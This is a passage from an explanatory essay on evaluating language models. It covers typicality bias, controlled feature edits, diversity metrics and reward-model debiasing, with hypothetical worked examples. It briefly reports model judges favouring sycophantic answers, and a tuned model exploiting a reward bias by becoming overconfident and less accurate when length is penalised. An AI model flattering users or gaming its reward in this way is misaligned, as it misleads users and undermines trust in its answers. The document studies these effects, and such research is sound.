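Good text is often also probable, so a correlation between ratings and log-likelihood doesn't prove a typicality bias. Researchers can try to remove the effect of quality statistically, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues did with HelpSteer's correctness scores, but a score that measures quality imperfectly can leave some of that effect in place.

### What a rough quality score misses

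Consider a hypothetical case, taken from no published study, in which raters have no typicality bias at all. Their ratings equal true quality exactly, and quality has a correlation of 0.4 with log-likelihood. A researcher can't observe true quality and has to use a score with a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60 percent of its variation reflects quality and the rest is random error. The researcher then fits a regression that predicts ratings from this score and from log-likelihood. With every variable in standard units, the weight on log-likelihood is

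$$b = \frac{\rho(1-R)}{1-R\rho^2} = \frac{0.4 \times (1-0.6)}{1-0.6 \times 0.4^2} \approx 0.18$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and log-likelihood and $R$ is the reliability of the score.

The correct weight on log-likelihood is zero. The estimated weight differs from zero because the score measures only part of true quality, and log-likelihood is correlated with the part it misses. A larger dataset doesn't remove this false effect. With 10,000 texts the standard error would be about 0.006, so the effect would look certain. Comparing only texts with equal scores doesn't remove it either, because the more probable of two such texts will still be better on average.

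Averaging several raters' scores for each text raises reliability and shrinks the false weight, provided the raters' errors are independent.

| Raters per text | Reliability of the average | False weight on log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

But averaging removes only random error. If the score leaves out something that raters value, such as clarity, adding raters won't correct the omission. The false weight can also be negative. In literary fiction, for example, the better text may be the less probable one, and a rough quality score could then hide a real typicality bias.

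### Editing one feature of an answer

An experimenter can avoid the problem by changing only one feature of a text. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). For each feature, they had a model rewrite answers to 100 questions to increase that feature. In one example, the model turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

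A rewrite also changes things nobody asked for, such as small errors or sentence rhythm. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the edited answer again to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so the effects of the model's own habits should largely cancel out.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three model judges. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with people 39.4 percent of the time. Reward models disagreed with people most often about jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs. Model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about 50 percent of the time.

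The disagreement rates are hard to interpret on their own. If people's verdicts on a feature were close to coin tosses, any model would disagree with them about half the time. The published formula also counts a tie as a vote against the edited answer, so it marks a model wrong for picking the edited answer in a tied pair.

The researchers measured how preferences changed with the difference in a feature between two answers. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so people slightly disfavored the features overall, while the reward models favored them. But people favored lists about as often as the reward models did.

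Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the answer with the list was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. Not all of Skywork's labels come from people, so the reward models may have learned some of these preferences from other models.

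Some edits changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer also contains more jargon and adds a recommendation to exercise at least 30 minutes a day. The vague answers leave out specific facts, so people who disliked them may have been responding to a real loss of quality.

The method would suit typicality well, though it is not one of the five features. An experimenter could replace ordinary phrases with less expected ones that mean the same thing, check with a base model that the log-likelihood has fallen, and ask people which version is better. The second rewrite would be especially important because a model tends to rewrite text in its usual phrasing. If the model had rewritten only one version, that version might end up more predictable whatever the instructions were.

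### Reversing a difference in length

Quality can be so closely linked to another feature, such as length, that hardly any natural pairs of outputs separate the two. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Practicing lawyers compared the answers and chose the one of higher intended quality 66.9 percent of the time. But the answer of higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly.

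The researchers then reversed the difference. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

$$n_{\text{excellent}} + (n_{\text{excellent}} - n_{\text{weaker}})$$

words, where each $n$ is the length of an answer in the original pair. If the excellent answer has 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target is 1,300, so the weaker answer is now 300 words longer instead of 300 words shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before.

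| Comparison | Excellent answer chosen before | Chosen after reversal | Length part | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate (180 pairs) | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Excellent and good (120 pairs) | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 points | 4.6 points |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 points | 7.0 points |

The last two columns come from a simple model. Let $L$ be the advantage an answer gets from being longer, and $Q$ the advantage the excellent answer gets from everything else. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$, then

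$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving for the two parts gives

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}), \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{before}} + p_{\text{after}} - 1)$$

Across all 300 pairs, the excellent answers had a 20.3-point lead over an even split. Length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66 percent. The estimate is imprecise because only 12 lawyers took part. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6 to 57 percent.

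Yang and colleagues warn that this split doesn't cleanly separate length bias from quality. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer may change more than its length. If the longer versions of the weaker answers were better, enough to win five more points for that reason alone, the part due to length would be 10.8 points instead of 13.3, and the remaining part 9.5 instead of 7.0. If the added words were padding that made the answers worse, the split would instead understate the part due to length.

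In the original comparisons, a wider gap in length didn't reliably make lawyers more likely to choose the answer that was both better and longer. They chose it in 64.0 percent of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7 percent of those with the largest. Lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

The same calculation would work for typicality. If the better answer in a pair is more predictable by 0.4 nats per token, the experimenter would rewrite the other to close that gap and ask the same people to judge the pair again. The same warning would apply, since making a text more predictable may also remove its mistakes.

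### Answers that are equally good but divide raters

Typicality bias concerns answers of equal quality, but people often disagree about which answers are equally good. Suppose 25 people rate two jokes from 1 to 5. All of them give the first joke a 3. The second gets ten 5s, five 3s and ten 1s, which also averages 3. A panel of three people can't reliably tell the two jokes apart. Three random raters would all give the second joke a 5 about one time in 16, and would all give it a 1 just as often.

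*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected enough ratings to study such answers. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, it collected 25 ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 judgments of each of 10 pairs of answers. It then compared people's average judgments with scores from reward models and model judges, and with the perplexities of 56 language models. The table gives rank correlations for all 500 pairs and for the 60 percent of pairs that people rated most similar in quality.

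| Source of the score | All pairs | Pairs most similar in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B reward model, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o judge, overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The scores also correlated less with people's preferences on pairs where raters disagreed. For the Tülu reward model, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.25 among the 85 percent of pairs with the most disagreement, and it fell further in smaller, more disputed groups.

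Part of the drop could come from how the pairs were selected. Pairs of similar quality have a narrower range of human scores, which lowers the correlation even if the model distinguishes the answers as well as before. If the spread of human scores halves, for example, a correlation of 0.43 falls to about 0.23. Model scores therefore predict people's preferences poorly in close cases, but the results don't show that models have a special weakness there.

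Jiang and colleagues worry mainly about training. If a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, the model tuned on those scores learns to favor the higher-scoring one, and even a small gap in reward can have a large effect.

Perplexity-based scores from the 56 language models had correlations with human preferences of 0.31 to 0.46, higher than those for all the model judges and five of the six reward models. This could reflect a liking for predictable text, but only if the scores rise as perplexity falls, which isn't stated in the paper's main text. Even then, the correlation could arise because good answers are more probable. It was weaker but still present among pairs of similar quality, and either a real bias or small remaining differences in quality could explain this.

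### Counting usable variety

HUSE can detect repetition but needs the model's probabilities. Other measures use only a set of outputs and count how many are both usable and different from each other.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. A small classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs that the researchers labeled, sorts a model's answers into groups, and the number of groups is the diversity score. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79 percent of 100 test pairs according to the main text, and 71 percent according to the appendix.

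A second score combines variety with quality. It assumes that after reading each answer, a user asks for another with probability $p$, which the researchers set at 0.8. For $k$ answers, the utility is

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\,u_i\,p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}}$$

where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise.

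Suppose one model tells the same coffee joke five times, and the joke deserves an 8. Another model tells five different jokes that each deserve a 6. A rater who sees one joke from each model will prefer the first. But utility counts a repeated joke only once, so the first model scores 2.4 and the second scores 6. The first model has the higher utility only if the chance that a user asks for another joke is below about one in four.

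The researchers drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1. GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. The small Llama 3.2 1B gave the most, 6.7, but its utility, which also reflects quality, was only 2.8 because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had slightly less variety (5.7) but the highest utility (4.6). Including quality therefore changed the ranking, though all of these models are now old.

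The quality scores came from the Skywork reward model in the table above, whose correlation with people's choices between open-ended answers was only 0.16. A reward model that favors a particular style could therefore distort the utility score. Zhang and colleagues also point out that variety is useful when someone asks for a dice roll, but that a person asking which car to buy may want consistent advice.

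Researchers can check the quality of code more directly by running it. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) ran programs that models had written for 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all of those inputs, even if their code differed. One measure divided the number of different valid programs by the number of attempts.

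Suppose a base model writes ten programs, of which two run, and those two do different things. Its score is 0.2. If nine of a tuned model's ten programs run and together do four different things, it scores 0.4, although its working programs are less varied. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern. Preference-tuned models had less variety among their valid programs but wrote so many more valid ones that they scored higher. The Olmo 3 comparison of correct answers, by contrast, excluded wrong answers instead of counting them against the model.

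The study's other measure for code compares programs in pairs and, as published, counts a working program and a broken one as different. A set of two identical working programs and two broken ones therefore scores 0.67, the same as four working programs split evenly between two kinds. The version for stories avoids this by multiplying the quality scores of both texts, but those scores come from GPT-4.1 mini, so any bias in that model's scoring affects the result.

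### When correcting one bias creates another

If developers remove one bias from a reward model, the tuned model may exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives an example with length. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

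Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The likely reasons are that the penalty discouraged cautious qualifications, which add words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence lowered accuracy, because shorter answers may have been less accurate for other reasons.

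Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have revealed the shift, which appears only in answers that a model writes after training on the new reward. The paper proves that such a test can give identical results for a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 earlier works it surveys reported enough evidence to rule out either failure. The paper recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two starting models, or to select from their answers, and then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy.

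Corrections can also reverse a bias without improving overall accuracy. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested corrections on the answer pairs in RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard pairs. The results for one reward model, FsfairX, were as follows.

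| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons linked to style held constant | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length did not change the reward model's overall accuracy, but the model became much better at recognizing plain good answers and much worse at recognizing elaborate ones. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, holding neurons constant, avoided this trade-off but barely changed the original bias in this reward model.

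Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the answer with an added feature was labeled as the worse one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with large drops for jargon and vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy, because the retrained models preferred these features less often than people did.

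Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, correct several biases at once and choose the corrections separately for each dataset. They tested five reward models on deliberately difficult pairs, in which people had preferred the answer with the less favored style. Average accuracy rose from 33 to 51 percent, which is still no better than random guessing. When they used one corrected reward model to select answers and to train a model, unnecessary length and sycophancy fell, while a model judge rated overall quality about the same.

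These corrections don't target typicality. A correction that penalized predictable text might encourage jargon. It might also encourage mistakes, since base models tend to assign lower probability to false statements than to true ones.

### A worked comparison of two samplers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people prefer text sampled from only the most likely tokens to text sampled from a wider range, and whether predictable wording explains any preference. The plan and results below are hypothetical.

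1. Try the same number of settings for each sampler on practice prompts, then fix one setting for each.
2. Have each sampler answer 400 new prompts, ten times per prompt.
3. For each prompt, pair an answer from one sampler with an answer of similar length from the other. Ask five people who don't know the source which is better.
4. Make a second set of pairs that also match in per-token log-likelihood to within 0.1 nats, using a base model unrelated to the one that wrote the text. Ask five other people to judge these.
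5. For 100 of the prompts, show three new people five answers from the same sampler together. Ask them to discard any unusable answers and sort the rest into kinds.
6. Report log-likelihood and length beside every score.

The number of prompts matters more than the number of raters per prompt. If the share of people who would prefer the cautious sampler's answer varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 400 prompts with five raters each has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The same number of judgments spread over 40 prompts with 50 raters each gives a standard error of about 4.8 points. Five raters per pair are still enough to show which pairs divide opinion.

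The results might look like this.

| Measure | Cautious sampler | Wide sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood per token | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Preferred for quality, ordinary pairs | 60% | 40% |
| Preferred for quality, pairs matched on log-likelihood | 52% | 48% |
| Usable kinds of answer out of five | 1.8 | 3.1 |

In this example, someone who needs a single answer should use the cautious sampler, and someone who wants several options should use the wide one. The cautious sampler's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 2 when the texts are equally predictable. This 8-point drop has a standard error of about 2.5, so it is unlikely to be chance.

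Predictability, or something that goes with it, therefore explains most of the lead. But we can't tell from the matched pairs whether raters liked familiar wording or noticed that the less predictable texts contained more mistakes. The pairs are also unusual, because matching tends to select the cautious sampler's least predictable answers and the wide sampler's most predictable ones. As the earlier experiment with likelihood-matched pairs suggested, two texts can have the same average likelihood even if one contains a bizarre word, so the researcher should also report the least probable token in each text.

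Edited pairs could help show whether raters prefer typical answers because they are better or because they are typical. The researcher would take 200 answers and make two versions of each with the same content, one in common wording and one in less common wording, with log-probabilities about 0.6 nats per token apart. The same model would rewrite both versions, and a separate group would check that neither had gained errors or lost information. Five people would then choose the better version of each answer.

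With 200 pairs, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. If people chose the more predictible version about 59 percent of the time, as the HelpSteer estimate implies for a gap of this size, typicality bias would be the most likely explanation for the cautious sampler's win. If they split evenly, the sampler more likely won by making fewer mistakes.
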